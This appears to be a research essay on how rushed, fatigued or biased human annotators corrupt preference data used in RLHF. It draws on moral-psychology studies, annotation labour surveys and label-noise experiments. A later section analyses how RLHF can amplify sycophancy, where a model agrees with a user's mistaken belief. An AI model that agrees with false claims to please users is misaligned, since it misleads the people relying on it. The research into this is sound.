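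Neither overall difference was statistically significant. The share of people willing to push the stranger rose from 15% to 25% under time pressure, the opposite of what Greene's theory predicts. Guessing could explain this rise, since it pulls answers towards 50%, and the rise is what would happen if 29% of the hurried group had answered at random. But on the switch dilemma the hurried group's answers were further from 50%, so guessing cannot explain both results.

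Reading probably took most of the time, because the footbridge dilemma is about 120 words long in English and takes nearly 30 seconds to read at 250 words a minute. In *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, Rehren (2024) notes that time pressure may often reduce comprehension instead of reflection. Time pressure may affect annotators the same way, since they have much more to read.

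Rehren combined 68 studies with 14,003 participants. The studies used time limits, distracting tasks, fatigue or stress, and instructions to think more or less carefully. On average, people with more opportunity to reflect were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several, by 0.06 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12). That would shift an evenly split opinion by two or three percentage points. The effect fell just short of statistical significance, and small studies that contradicted Greene's theory seemed to be missing from the published record. After one standard correction for this, the estimate was −0.02.

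Results also varied widely, though far more within studies than between them. Student samples showed a small effect in the predicted direction (0.15), while studies that combined several methods of encouraging or preventing reflection showed a slight effect in the opposite direction (−0.09). In nearly half the studies, researchers did not check whether their method had changed how people thought. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?*, a 2025 study, describes the question as still under debate. Any consistent effect of haste on these judgments is probably very small.

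### What dilemmas can reveal about annotation

An average can stay the same while individuals change their minds in opposite directions, so a better way to test hurried moral judgments is to ask the same person twice, once in a hurry and once with time to think. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys did this with dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save more. Quinlan and Cohen (2025) report in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* that about 74% of the pairs of answers favoured the sacrifice both times and another 10% rejected it both times, so about 84% of quick judgments stayed the same after reflection. People may have repeated their first answer partly to be consistent, but the figure makes it unlikely that hurried moral judgments are mostly noise.

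Hurried annotators may still judge norms badly. A sacrificial dilemma is short, and the reader knows for certain every relevant fact and what each choice will do. The annotator of the pills question has to find the moral issue in two long answers before judging it. Haste could cause mistakes at that stage, which sacrificial dilemmas leave out almost entirely.

Most of these experiments also measured which options people favoured, not whether they were right. Quinlan and Cohen criticise researchers for treating every choice to save the larger number as the product of cost-benefit reasoning. An even split might mean that half the participants reasoned about consequences and half about duties, or that everyone answered at random, and Bradley-Terry scores are ambiguous in the same way.

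People also don't always judge a described situation as they would treat a real one. Quinlan and Cohen discuss an experiment in which participants believed that five mice would receive a painful but harmless electric shock unless they pressed a button to divert it to a single mouse. Of these participants, 16% let the five mice be shocked, compared with 34% of those who read about the same choice. Annotators read about the mother and her pills, so their judgments may differ from what they would do in the family's place.

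### Whether quick judgments should count

Philosophers disagree about how much weight quick moral judgments deserve, even if they usually match slower ones. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls proposed setting aside judgments that people make with hesitation or little confidence, when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from one answer. He called the rest considered judgments, made by people with the ability, opportunity and desire to reach a correct decision. Rawls used them to test general principles of justice, adjusting both principles and judgments until they fitted together, a state he called reflective equilibrium.

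Many preference labels would not qualify as considered judgments. A forced choice records hesitant and confident answers the same way. Annotators paid per item earn more per hour by deciding faster, whichever answer they choose. In an earlier paper (1951), Rawls also asked that considered judgments follow a careful inquiry into the facts and remain stable over time. The annotators in PluriHarms who gave very different harm ratings to reworded versions of the same request would have failed the stability test.

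Rawls's standard may be too strict for AI training labels, which he was not writing about. People make competent moral judgments every day without formal inquiry. Someone can see at once that a reply mocking a grieving widow is cruel, and an hour's thought would add nothing. In the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionist model, as Tinghög and colleagues describe it, moral judgments come mainly from automatic emotional responses, and people typically reason afterwards to justify them. If so, giving annotators more time would improve their explanations but leave most of their labels unchanged. The small average effect in Rehren's analysis is compatible with this.

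If people construct preferences as they answer, an annotator who reflects for ten minutes may construct a different preference instead of finding a truer one. A defender of Rawls can reply that the slower preference at least takes more of the relevant considerations into account. On the pills question, those would include the mother's own wishes, which a hurried annotator might overlook.

There is good reason to trust annotators' quick judgments of obvious cruelty, but much less reason to trust their quick judgments about the proper role of a machine. People have long practice at recognising cruelty and broken promises, and they see how others react when they get it wrong. Few have practised deciding how far a chatbot should help one adult manage another, and an annotator who chooses badly may never hear of it. Converse found that people's opinions became less stable as the subject moved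 further from their daily lives.

Requiring considered judgments also faces a democratic objection. Voters do not have to prove that they have thought carefully, and representatives need no expertise in ethics. In the authority role, annotators' views count because of who the annotators are. But this argument is clearer against requiring expertise than against requiring attention. Coyne mentions the philosopher David Estlund's comparison of political representatives to juries, whose verdicts people should accept partly because jurors are chosen at random and partly because juries tend to find the truth. Jurors hear the evidence before they vote, but an annotator who skims two long answers takes in very little of what they are judging.

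The democratic argument also applies only where annotators have real power to decide. A company that removes annotators who disagree with its designers cannot claim that the remaining labels carry public authority. Coyne warns that a developer who claims this may appear to share responsibility for the model's behaviour while keeping control of it.

### Whether moral experts would do better

If ordinary annotators lack practice at moral questions, a developer could hire professional philosophers, but their judgments can also depend on the order in which they read cases. In a 2012 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman presented pairs of scenarios, including versions of the trolley problem, in different orders to philosophers, other academics and people outside academia. The order should not matter, because the facts of each case stay the same. But people who first read about pushing a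 stranger in front of a trolley to save others tend to judge diverting the trolley with a switch more harshly afterwards. Philosophers showed order effects about as large as those in the other two groups, and the order also influenced which general moral principles they endorsed at the end.

In a second study, published in 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested framing as well as order. The framing test described the same outcomes of an epidemic either as lives saved or as deaths. Philosophers were no less susceptible to these effects than other academics. They did no better if they said they knew the trolley problem, had held a stable opinion on it beforehand or were experts on the issue. Making participants wait and encouraging them to consider other ways of describing the case did not reduce the effects either. Rehren's meta-analysis includes the study with 2,686 participants, far more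 than any other study.

This result counts against the hope that expertise and a little extra thought will stabilise moral judgments. But the scenarios were brief and built to set one moral intuition against another, and a short pause in an online survey is far from the careful inquiry Rawls had in mind. A philosopher whose verdicts on trolley problems are unstable may still be good at other parts of an annotator's work. Schwitzgebel and Cushman did not test, for example, whether philosophers are quicker than most people to notice that answer A treats the mother as an obstacle.

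Even a reliable moral expert would suit only some of the roles. An annotator who extends the designers' judgment needs to know the company's policy more than moral theory. A panel of philosophers would be a poor sample of the community and would have no authority to speak for the public. Moral expertise would be most useful as evidence about what is really right, but philosophers disagree about whether there are moral facts. Medical knowledge is relevant to the choice between A and B whatever one thinks about moral facts, because a geriatric nurse can say what tends to happen when relatives take over someone's pills.

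Annotators judge many items in a row, so order effects should concern developers whoever the annotators are. Someone who has just seen an answer that helps a user control a partner's money may be harsher on the script for persuading the mother. These effects should partly cancel out across the group if each annotator sees the items in a different order, but they push the labels in the same direction if everyone works through the same list.

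## Time limits and fatigue in real annotation work

Paid annotators may judge items for hours at a stretch, so the quality of a label may depend on how much time they get for it and how many items they have already judged. Because companies publish little about either, much of the evidence comes from similar jobs, such as rating search results, or from the workers themselves.

### How long a judgment takes

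A trained annotator takes about a minute to compare two replies in a short conversation. He, Qi and colleagues (*PERSONAJUDGE*, 2026) timed professional in-house annotators as they judged pairs from HH-RLHF. Twenty-one people each judged 100 pairs for helpfulness, and 21 each judged 100 pairs for harmlessness; ten people did both. The average judgment took 57 seconds for helpfulness and 56 for harmlessness, and half took 48 seconds or less.

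These conditions were easy, because the researchers chose conversations of three to five turns to avoid overloading people and let them stop after any batch of ten. They also subtracted pauses of more than 30 seconds, which removes breaks but may remove some long stretches of reading too. At 250 words a minute, a person can read about 240 words in 57 seconds. If the ten paragraphs about warfarin averaged 50 words each, reading them once would take two minutes, and checking them would take longer.

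Afterwards, the annotators watched a replay of each judgment and explained it aloud, which took about five minutes per judgment. They had already chosen, so this doesn't measure how long a careful judgment takes. He and colleagues acknowledge that some of the explanations may be rationalisations. At these speeds, 100 judgments take just over an hour and a half without explanations and nine or ten hours with them.

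Annotators could also call a pair neutral, and did so in 31% of helpfulness judgments and 44% of harmlessness judgments. A forced choice would have turned all of these into votes for A or B. Among the ten people who did both tasks, those who chose neutral more often than others in one task tended to do so in the other, so choosing neutral seems to be partly a personal habit.

### Fatigue and habit in a search engine's logs

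He and colleagues did not measure fatigue. *The Crowd is Made of People* (Thomas, Kazai and colleagues, 2022) analysed much larger records from a different job, rating results for Microsoft's search engine Bing. In the main task, a judge rated one web page for one search on a five-point scale from "bad" to "perfect", which the researchers converted to scores from 0 to 100. Microsoft paid these judges by the hour, required them to read tens of pages of guidelines and pass a test, and audited their work.

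The table shows how the labels varied with things that should not matter.

| Influence | Change in the labels |
|---|---|
| Time of day | From 3.8 points below average to 2.7 above |
| Day of the week | From 1.0 point below average to 1.2 above |
| Each further hour in a session | 1.1 points higher |
| Each earlier page seen from the same website | 0.5 points higher |
| Starting a session with a "perfect" label | Later "perfect" labels 47% more common |
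| Each extra kind of task in a day | 0.3% less accurate on items with known answers |

Judges gave their lowest scores between about 2 and 6 a.m. The pattern remained when the researchers accounted for different people working at different hours. The influence of the first label faded after about ten more labels.

As a session went on, judges gave higher scores, varied them less from page to page, and worked faster. Each label took 0.16 seconds less than the one before, so the hundredth would take about 16 seconds less than the first. Thomas and colleagues think judges were putting in less thought rather than gaining skill, because a tired person may find it easier to assume a page is adequate than to check. They concede the screen layout may have made good scores easier to click. During long sessions at night, however, scores fell, so tired judges do not always become more generous. The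 fatigue figures do not measure how many scores became wrong.

The drift is small compared with the differences between people. Even among the middle half of judges, the most generous scored 13 points higher than the strictest. Such differences tend to average out when many people label the same items, but a shift that affects everyone does not. In April 2021, one of Bing's quality measures, which normally moves by about 0.1 points, changed by almost 1.5 nearly overnight. The researchers knew of no change to the search engine that could explain it, and the measure returned to normal when they collected new labels. The biggest changes were mostly in countries where many people had just begun observing a religious festival. The researchers suspect that judges were tired or hungry, but did not interview them.

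Shifts in annotators' generosity should matter less for preference labels than for search scores, because they affect both answers in a pair. They do matter when annotators score answers one at a time, as they might with a rubric. Reduced effort does harm in both formats, because a tired annotator who assumes a plausible answer is adequate will miss dangerous advice, such as to double a dose.

Microsoft also asked judges which of two pages of search results they preferred, a task closer to choosing between two AI outputs. Experienced judges favoured the page on the left by about 2%. In another test, untrained judges compared an ordinary page with a copy on a neon green background that made the text hard to read. When the green page was on the left, 32% preferred it, compared with 21% when it was on the right. The same gap would have appeared if 11% of the judges had clicked on the left page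 regardless of what it showed.

The task-switching result is the only one in the table that measures accuracy. It comes from more than 100,000 people who completed over 300 million small tasks. On this estimate, someone who does ten kinds of task in a day is about 3% less accurate than someone who does one. Switching may not be the cause, since people may also switch tasks because they are doing badly. Thomas and colleagues expect larger effects among workers with less training and more reason to hurry.

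### Timers, pay and unfamiliar tasks

Many AI annotators have reason to hurry. AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and the nonprofit TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The respondents worked for 28 contractors in jobs that included rating chatbot answers and search results, and writing content. Their median pay was $15 an hour, and 55% had at least one other job, so some may have been tired before they began work.

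Employers set an "average estimated time" per task for 69% of respondents, and more than half of this group said it was often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% said they at least occasionally skipped a task or passed it on for lack of time.

Workers at three companies described time limits of about five minutes. One, who checked facts all day, felt "like a factory worker for knowledge". Another said some projects allowed five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. Reading a 1,000-word essay at 250 words a minute takes four minutes, which would leave one minute for grading and feedback. A third worker had five minutes to decide whether a video broke the rules, even if it lasted three hours, and said that taking ten minutes would still earn only five minutes' pay. Under that pay system, an annotator who goes over the limit to check a doubtful claim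 isn't paid for the extra time, which encourages satisficing.

Employers may set time limits without realising how short they are. In an article about Amazon's crowd-work platform Mechanical Turk, The Nation observed that even well-meaning employers may underestimate how long a task takes if they have little experience with it, and may forget to allow for fatigue and breaks.

Annotators also need to know what the employer wants. Only 14% of respondents found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear, and 36% said their training was not effective. Several times a week or more, 46% said, they got tasks they were not adequately trained for. The report's headline claim is that 87% regularly get such tasks, but that figure seems to count everyone who did not answer "never".

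Some tasks require knowledge that the annotator lacks. According to the same report, Google used to encourage raters to skip specialised answers outside their expertise, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. An annotator following the new guidance could approve of the warfarin answer's tone without judging the dose. Review does not always correct such gaps. A worker with business expertise said a reviewer without it had marked down their response, and that managers preferred workers to raise their average by doing more tasks instead of appealing.

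Journalists have heard similar complaints. Casilli, in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, reposts a 2025 Guardian article whose reporters spoke to ten of Google's AI trainers. Workers said that pay at the contractor GlobalLogic started at $16 an hour for general raters and $21 for "super raters". Slashdot notes that super raters need a master's degree or a doctorate. It also reports that in May 2023 a worker at Appen, another contractor, warned the US Congress in a letter that the pace of work would make Google's chatbot Bard "faulty" and "dangerous".

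Some projects pay much better. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) revealed in September 2026 that people were reading ChatGPT users' messages to improve OpenAI's models. The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, a Russian account of the story, says that OpenAI was recruiting hundreds of contractors to critique the chatbot's replies. They were learning to correct replies that flattered the user or presented the chatbot as human, which largely requires normative judgment. One reviewer reported earning more than $50 an hour. OpenAI said it tries to remove personal details before contractors see a conversation, and Anthropic confirmed that people also review chats from users who have opted in. In their responses, neither company said how much time reviewers get.

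### How far workers' accounts can be trusted

The Alphabet Workers Union (2025) and its partner recruited respondents through social media and workers' networks, where people with grievances are probably more likely to answer. The union also has an interest in exposing bad conditions, and it addressed the findings to policymakers. Other workers are more content. In the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, a journalist who labels AI-generated videos says the job gave him the financial stability to keep freelancing.

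WageIndicator's *Ghostwork* describes a European survey that reached a broader group. Researchers posted it as a small task on the work platforms themselves instead of relying on workers' groups to spread it, and more than 5,000 people completed it. A similar survey could show how common short time limits are, whereas the 160 American responses mainly establish that such limits exist at several companies.

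Neither the American survey nor the interviews can provide error rates, because nobody compared these workers' labels with correct answers. Workers may also overestimate or underestimate how much time they need. The doctoral students in the study by Huang and colleagues were highly confident but missed many planted errors, so annotators who think they have enough time may be missing errors too.

Companies are better placed to measure how accuracy changes with the time allowed or the hours worked. Their platforms can record how long each judgment takes, and many already mix in test items with known answers.

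### Annotators who use AI to do the work

Some annotators save time or effort by asking a chatbot. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported on the technology site 404 Media that multiple OpenAI contractors had lost their work for doing so. The details here come from International Business Times Australia's summary of the story, *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*. 404 Media interviewed three contractors and reviewed internal documents. According to one document, some projects can involve more than 10,000 people. One contractor said that colleagues used AI "all the time" and that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands.

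Two of the three worked for Mercor. The company replied that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken this rule. The dismissals and the reply show that annotators use AI against the rules, but not how often.

Annotators can turn to chatbots out of fear of making mistakes as well as laziness. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* retells New Scientist interviews with trainers under assumed names. "Carol" began using a chatbot to check her work against the guidelines because she was terrified of losing her income, and later found it easier to run everything through one. "Alice" said that only the most careless get caught. "Bob", who had used AI himself before his employer promoted him to catch others, relied on a tool that took screenshots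 at random.

The instructions for reviewers on OpenAI projects call AI detectors unreliable and tell reviewers not to use them, but to judge the overall pattern instead. Warning signs of AI use include repetitive phrasing, heavy use of dashes and unusually fast work. Only unusual speed applies to a preference label without a written explanation, and an annotator can hide it by waiting before clicking.

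Another contractor, who had trained models for several firms, told 404 Media that they either chose outputs at random or deliberately picked the worst. These labels don't result from cognitive limits, but a developer cannot tell a single random choice from an honest mistake.

Labels from a chatbot may even look better than labels that annotators decide themselves. Annotators who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree with one another, and a developer who measures quality by agreement could mistake this for careful work. The labels would also reflect the chatbot's preferences, such as the liking for headings and bullet points that most of the AI judges showed in *Judging the Judges*.

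## How errors of judgment reach the trained model

An annotator who clicks at random and one who copies a chatbot's verdicts may produce the same number of wrong labels, but their errors affect the trained model differently. Collecting more labels can make up for random clicks, but not for a chatbot's preferences or any other bias that annotators share.

### Random errors weaken a preference

Suppose careful annotators choose answer B over answer A with probability p, and a slip, such as clicking the wrong button, reverses each choice with probability e. B receives the label when an annotator chooses B without slipping, or chooses A and slips:

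share of labels for B = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

If 80% of annotators prefer response B to response A, but 20% of each group pick the other response by mistake, B gets 68% of the labels instead of 80%. B still wins, but its lead in Bradley-Terry score falls from 1.39 to 0.75. Guessing has the same effect, but a guess matches the annotator's real preference half the time, so 40% of annotators guessing does as much harm as 20% making mistakes.

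If annotators prefer answer B more than half the time but record the opposite choice by mistake at a rate e, these slips multiply B's lead over 50% by 1 − 2e. The lead disappears when e reaches 0.5 and reverses only above that. When two answers are close, measuring the difference equally well takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels as it would without slips, which is 2.8 times as many at an error rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%.

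A developer who knows the error rate e can also recover the original 0.8 by calculating (0.68 − 0.2)/0.6. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of direct preference optimization that makes this correction during training, and puts most real error rates between 5% and 20%. But *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong, and *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) lists estimates from 15% to 42% for open datasets. Some of these estimates probably count differences of taste as errors. Because the estimates vary so much, a developer can hardly know which value of e to use in the correction.

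### A shared bias can reverse it

Suppose answer B is better than answer A by 0.3 on the Bradley-Terry scale, so careful annotators choose B 57% of the time. Hurried annotators add 0.5 to A's score for its fluency, a surface cue people rely on when they cannot check an answer. B then trails by 0.2, and they choose it only 45% of the time.

The bias changes about 12 labels in 100, fewer than the 20 in 100 reversed by slips in the first example, yet it changes the winner. Collecting more labels makes the wrong result more likely. With 101 labels from hurried annotators, B has a 16% chance of winning the majority by luck, but with 1,001 labels, the chance is below 0.1%.

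If only some annotators hurry, the result depends on how close the answers are. In this example, B keeps its majority until about 60% of annotators hurry. If B led by only 0.1, 20% hurrying would be enough to reverse the result.

Statisticians express the difference by splitting the expected squared error of an estimate into two parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance / number of labels

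The bias in the measured share of annotators who prefer B stays at 12 percentage points however many labels the developer collects, while the typical random error falls from about 5 points with 100 labels to 0.5 points with 10,000. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar split between bias and random error for training on many AI-generated labels and a few human ones. In its analysis, the best weight for the human labels rises with the AI's bias and with the number of human labels. It treats the human labels as correct, but the same reasoning would apply to a large set of hurried human labels and a small set of careful ones.

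### When a majority vote helps

Developers often ask several people to judge a pair and keep the majority's choice. The table shows how often the majority is right if all annotators are equally accurate and err independently.

| One annotator | Three annotators | Nine annotators | 101 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 73% | 98% |
| 45% | 43% | 38% | 16% |

Voting therefore magnifies whichever tendency the annotators already have. Independence here means that one annotator's mistake on a pair does not make the next annotator more likely to make it. This condition often fails because some pairs mislead nearly everyone. Suppose annotators are right 90% of the time on half the pairs and 30% of the time on the other half. Their average accuracy is 60%, as in the first row of the table. But a majority vote of nine annotators would be right on almost all the easy pairs and only 10% of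 the hard ones, so overall accuracy would fall to 55%.

Annotators who share an employer, a schedule or a set of guidelines may also make similar errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, illustrate the cost with a standard formula from survey statistics:

effective number of annotators = N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

N is the total number of annotators, n is the number in each group that works under the same conditions, and ρ is the correlation between the answers of people in the same group. With 1,000 annotators in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, they provide as much information as about 48 independent annotators. The correlation of 0.1 is illustrative, because nobody has measured it for RLHF annotators.

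*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) proposes giving less weight to unreliable annotators. This carries a similar risk if reliability is judged by agreement with the group, because when most annotators mistake a fluent answer for a good one, the careful minority will look unreliable.

### Swapping labels on purpose

Wu tested the effect of wrong labels by training reward models on the 160,800 training pairs in the HH-RLHF preference dataset after swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. He used two model sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters. He then used 8,552 unaltered pairs to measure how often each model scored the preferred answer higher and by how much on average, which he called the reward margin.

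The smaller model's margin halved when about 16% of labels were swapped, and the larger model's halved at about 33%. Accuracy fell far less. The smaller model's accuracy dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 with 20% and 4.5 with 30%. It fell to the level of guessing only at 50%, where the labels contain no information.

Most of this follows from the arithmetic of random flips. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, and with enough data, random flips below 50% don't change that order. They do shrink the score difference, which the formula predicts will halve at an error rate of 25% for close pairs and about 15% for pairs on which 95% of annotators agree. The smaller model roughly matched the formula, while the larger one was more robust than predicted.

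Accuracy can stay nearly steady while many individual rankings change. With 10% of labels swapped, the smaller model reversed its ranking of 11% of the test pairs. Its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6 pairs in 100 must have gone from right to wrong and about 5 from wrong to right, as judged by the recorded labels. Some of these reversals may be ordinary variation between training runs. The correlation between scores and length also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% swapped.

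HH-RLHF contained errors before Wu added any. He estimates that 10–15% of its labels were wrong, based on the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its annotators. But if each pair has a right answer and both groups err independently at the same rate, 63% agreement implies that about 25% of the labels were wrong. Swapping 16% of the labels at random would then raise the share of wrong labels to about 33%, so the smaller model may have tolerated more error than its halving point suggests.

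### Which errors do the most damage

Wu also compared errors on close pairs with errors on clear ones by swapping either the 30% of pairs with the smallest reward margins or the 30% with the largest. Swapping the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while swapping the clear pairs left it largely intact. In the smaller model, swapping the close pairs reversed 40% of verdicts, compared with 23% for the clear pairs.

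If this holds generally, it is a problem for developers, since annotators are most likely to make mistakes on close pairs. But the result is surprising, because in the Bradley-Terry model a wrong label on a clear pair moves the scores more than one on a close pair. *Two Minds Better Than One* also found that reward models trained on clear preferences learned faster and generalised better than those trained on ambiguous ones, which suggests that corrupting the clear pairs should do more harm. The model may have learned fine distinctions from Wu's close pairs that it could not have learned from other pairs. However, Wu tested only one dataset, and a pair with a small reward margin is not necessarily difficult for people.

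He then tested what happens when reward models trained at the smaller and larger error rates select answers. A language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest from a growing number of them. The reward model trained on the original labels then scored the selected answers. The score it gave rose by 0.335 when it also made the selections, and the gain shrank as the share of swapped labels grew. At 50% there was no gain, but the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen apparent progress.

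The lack of any gain at 50% is unsurprising, because those labels were equivalent to coin tosses. The judge was a reward model rather than a person, and had learned from the errors already in HH-RLHF. Wu did not train a language model with the corrupted scores, so the experiment does not show how much they would harm a full round of RLHF.

Wu's random swaps also leave out the features that make real errors dangerous, because by design they favour no subject, style or point of view. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* points out that disagreement is higher on complex or ambiguous prompts, so a reward model may receive mostly good labels on some subjects and mostly bad ones on others. Real errors can also be biased in one direction, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue inconsistent ratings are.

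### How training enlarges a shared bias

A small bias in the labels can become a large one in the model's behaviour, because training moves the language model towards whatever the reward model scores highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses this effect for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. In one example, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." A sycophantic model agrees, while an honest one explains that muscle cannot turn into fat.

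Shapira and colleagues start from the standard mathematical description of the final stage of RLHF. Training aims for high scores but penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. The ideal result is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(β × score)

where β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. Suppose the original model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and the reward model scores every agreeing answer 0.2 higher than every correcting one. That is the same size as the false lead in the fluency example. The table shows how often the trained model would agree, and what would happen if the reward model favoured the correcting answers by the same amount.

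| Strength of training (β) | Agreement if agreeing scores 0.2 higher | Agreement if correcting scores 0.2 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 23% | 17% |
| 5 | 40% | 8% |
| 10 | 65% | 3% |
| 20 | 93% | under 1% |

The effect on the trained model depends only on the product of β and the score difference. If random errors halve every score difference, a developer can restore the effect by doubling β. If errors reverse a difference, so that the worse response scores higher, no value of β can correct it, and increasing β makes the behaviour worse.

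Real answers of each kind receive a range of scores. Shapira and colleagues show that the change in agreement then equals

Cov(agreement, exp(β × score)) / average of exp(β × score)

calculated over the original model's answers. Agreement rises if agreeing answers tend to have higher values of exp(β × score). When training is weak, this comes down to whether agreeing answers score higher on average. When it is strong, the few highest-scoring answers matter most, so some outstanding corrections can reverse the effect. A model that never agrees with a false claim has no such behaviour for training to enlarge.

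Annotators' bias enters training when they compare an answer that agrees with a user's mistake with one that corrects it. Shapira and colleagues suggest that people might favour agreement because it seems kinder to the user or because they share the mistake. They cite Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the question judges the answers. They did not test whether time pressure increases the bias, but an annotator without time to look up the facts has less reason to reject the agreeing answer.

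One study tested how often reward models favor agreement with the user over accuracy. The researchers added a user's mistaken belief or a challenge to the model's answer to factual questions. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to agree with the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. Public reward models trained on human comparisons then scored all the answers. On about 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

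The researchers then used a reward model to select the best of several answers from a different language model. As the number of candidates grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where the reward model had given it higher scores and less common on the others, as the theory predicts. The same training can therefore make a model more honest on one question and more sycophantic on another. The language model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it.

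The 30–40% figure may partly reflect style. A model told to support the user may write more warmly or confidently, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. The mathematics also assumes unlimited data and ideal training. The evidence is stronger for the claim that a biased reward model shifts behaviour in a predictable direction than for any estimate of how often annotators cause the bias.

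They also derive the smallest correction that would stop agreement from increasing. In the table's example, a developer would subtract 0.2 from the score of every answer that agrees with the user's false belief. This requires a program that can detect such agreement, which is difficult when the user only hints at the belief.

### Whether working conditions could bias a whole workforce

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that annotators' mental state during work could be another source of shared bias. They suggest that prolonged strain, for instance from reading about abuse or self-harm for hours, may lead annotators to favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional comfort. They present no data from preference annotators to support this hypothesis.

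They write the share of labels that a reward model learns from as an average over annotators' states:

P(A over B) = average over states s of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A, s) − r(B, s))))

Here r(A, s) is the score an annotator in state s would give answer A. Suppose a rested annotator would score A 2 points above B, and a strained one would score it 1 point below. The rested annotator chooses A 88% of the time and the strained one 27%. If half the labels come from each state, 57% of them favor A, and the reward model learns a 0.3-point lead for A, which matches neither state's scores.

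In a simpler version, strain affects a fraction f of the labels and raises the chance of choosing a given answer by δ in those labels, so the total shift is f × δ. If strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by 15 percentage points in 20% of labels, an evenly split pair moves from 50% to 53%. That adds 0.12 to the score difference. At a β of 10, training would multiply the odds of the comforting answer over the other one by 3.3. Correlation between annotators' states makes the shift harder to measure but doesn't change its size.

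The sudden shift in Bing's labels at the start of a religious festival offers some indirect support for the idea, although its cause is unknown. Most evidence of psychological strain in data work comes from content moderators, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that little is known about people who compare chatbot answers.

A company could test this hypothesis with records it may already have. If the hypothesis is right, each annotator's preference for comforting answers should grow with exposure to distressing material, even after accounting for changes in topic, model version and guidelines. A controlled experiment could also compare judgments made under neutral and stressful conditions, though it would need ethical review.

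Outsiders can test only the predicted effect on models. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan to compare three training stages of one public model on 200 prompts, looking for language that offers comfort early and delays practical advice. They expect this language mainly in answers about grief or loneliness, whereas a general preference for warmth should affect answers on all subjects. The comparison would test whether the measurements work. Even a clear result would not show that strain had affected annotators' labels, because a company may deliberately train its chatbot to be comforting.

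### The case that RLHF tolerates bad labels

The success of RLHF is the strongest reason to doubt that annotators' errors matter much. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, yet people preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Training on the labels could not have produced such an improvement if they had been mostly noise.

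Experiments with deliberate errors support this. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) flipped labels in four preference datasets and trained four kinds of reward model on them. Performance was largely unaffected until 30–40% of the labels were flipped. The flips lowered the models' confidence without changing which response they scored higher, as the formula for random flips predicts. In one dataset, the flips also brought the models' confidence closer to their accuracy.

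*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar result for a newer model with 8 billion parameters. With 25% of its training labels replaced at random, the model scored 0.804 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 0.843 without the replacements. Its scores on safety questions held up especially well. Because a random label is still right about half the time, this is closer to flipping 12% of labels than 25%.

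Reporting accuracy as a percentage of a model's best can also make a loss look small. Shen and colleagues report that models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy after 30% of labels were flipped. But guessing already gives 50% accuracy. If a model's best accuracy were 70%, keeping 90% of it would mean 63%, a loss of about a third of the model's margin over guessing. Keeping 79% would mean 55%, barely better than guessing. The 79% came from a model with 7 billion parameters trained on HH-RLHF, so larger models do not always tolerate flipped labels better.

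Training on checkable answers seems to tolerate even more error. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025), a model still learned mathematics well when 60% of the answers in its training data were wrong, though not when 90% were. This result is a poor guide to the effect of wrong preference labels, because a wrong number in an answer key probably matches few of the model's attempts and so rewards very little, whereas a wrong preference label always rewards the worse answer.

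All these experiments used random errors. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead made the chance of an error depend on features of the item, such as length. Accuracy fell sharply as errors increased, especially with ordinary direct preference optimization. The paper also used a different method and different data from Shen and colleagues, so the pattern of errors may not fully explain the difference in results, but hurried reading would produce this kind of pattern.

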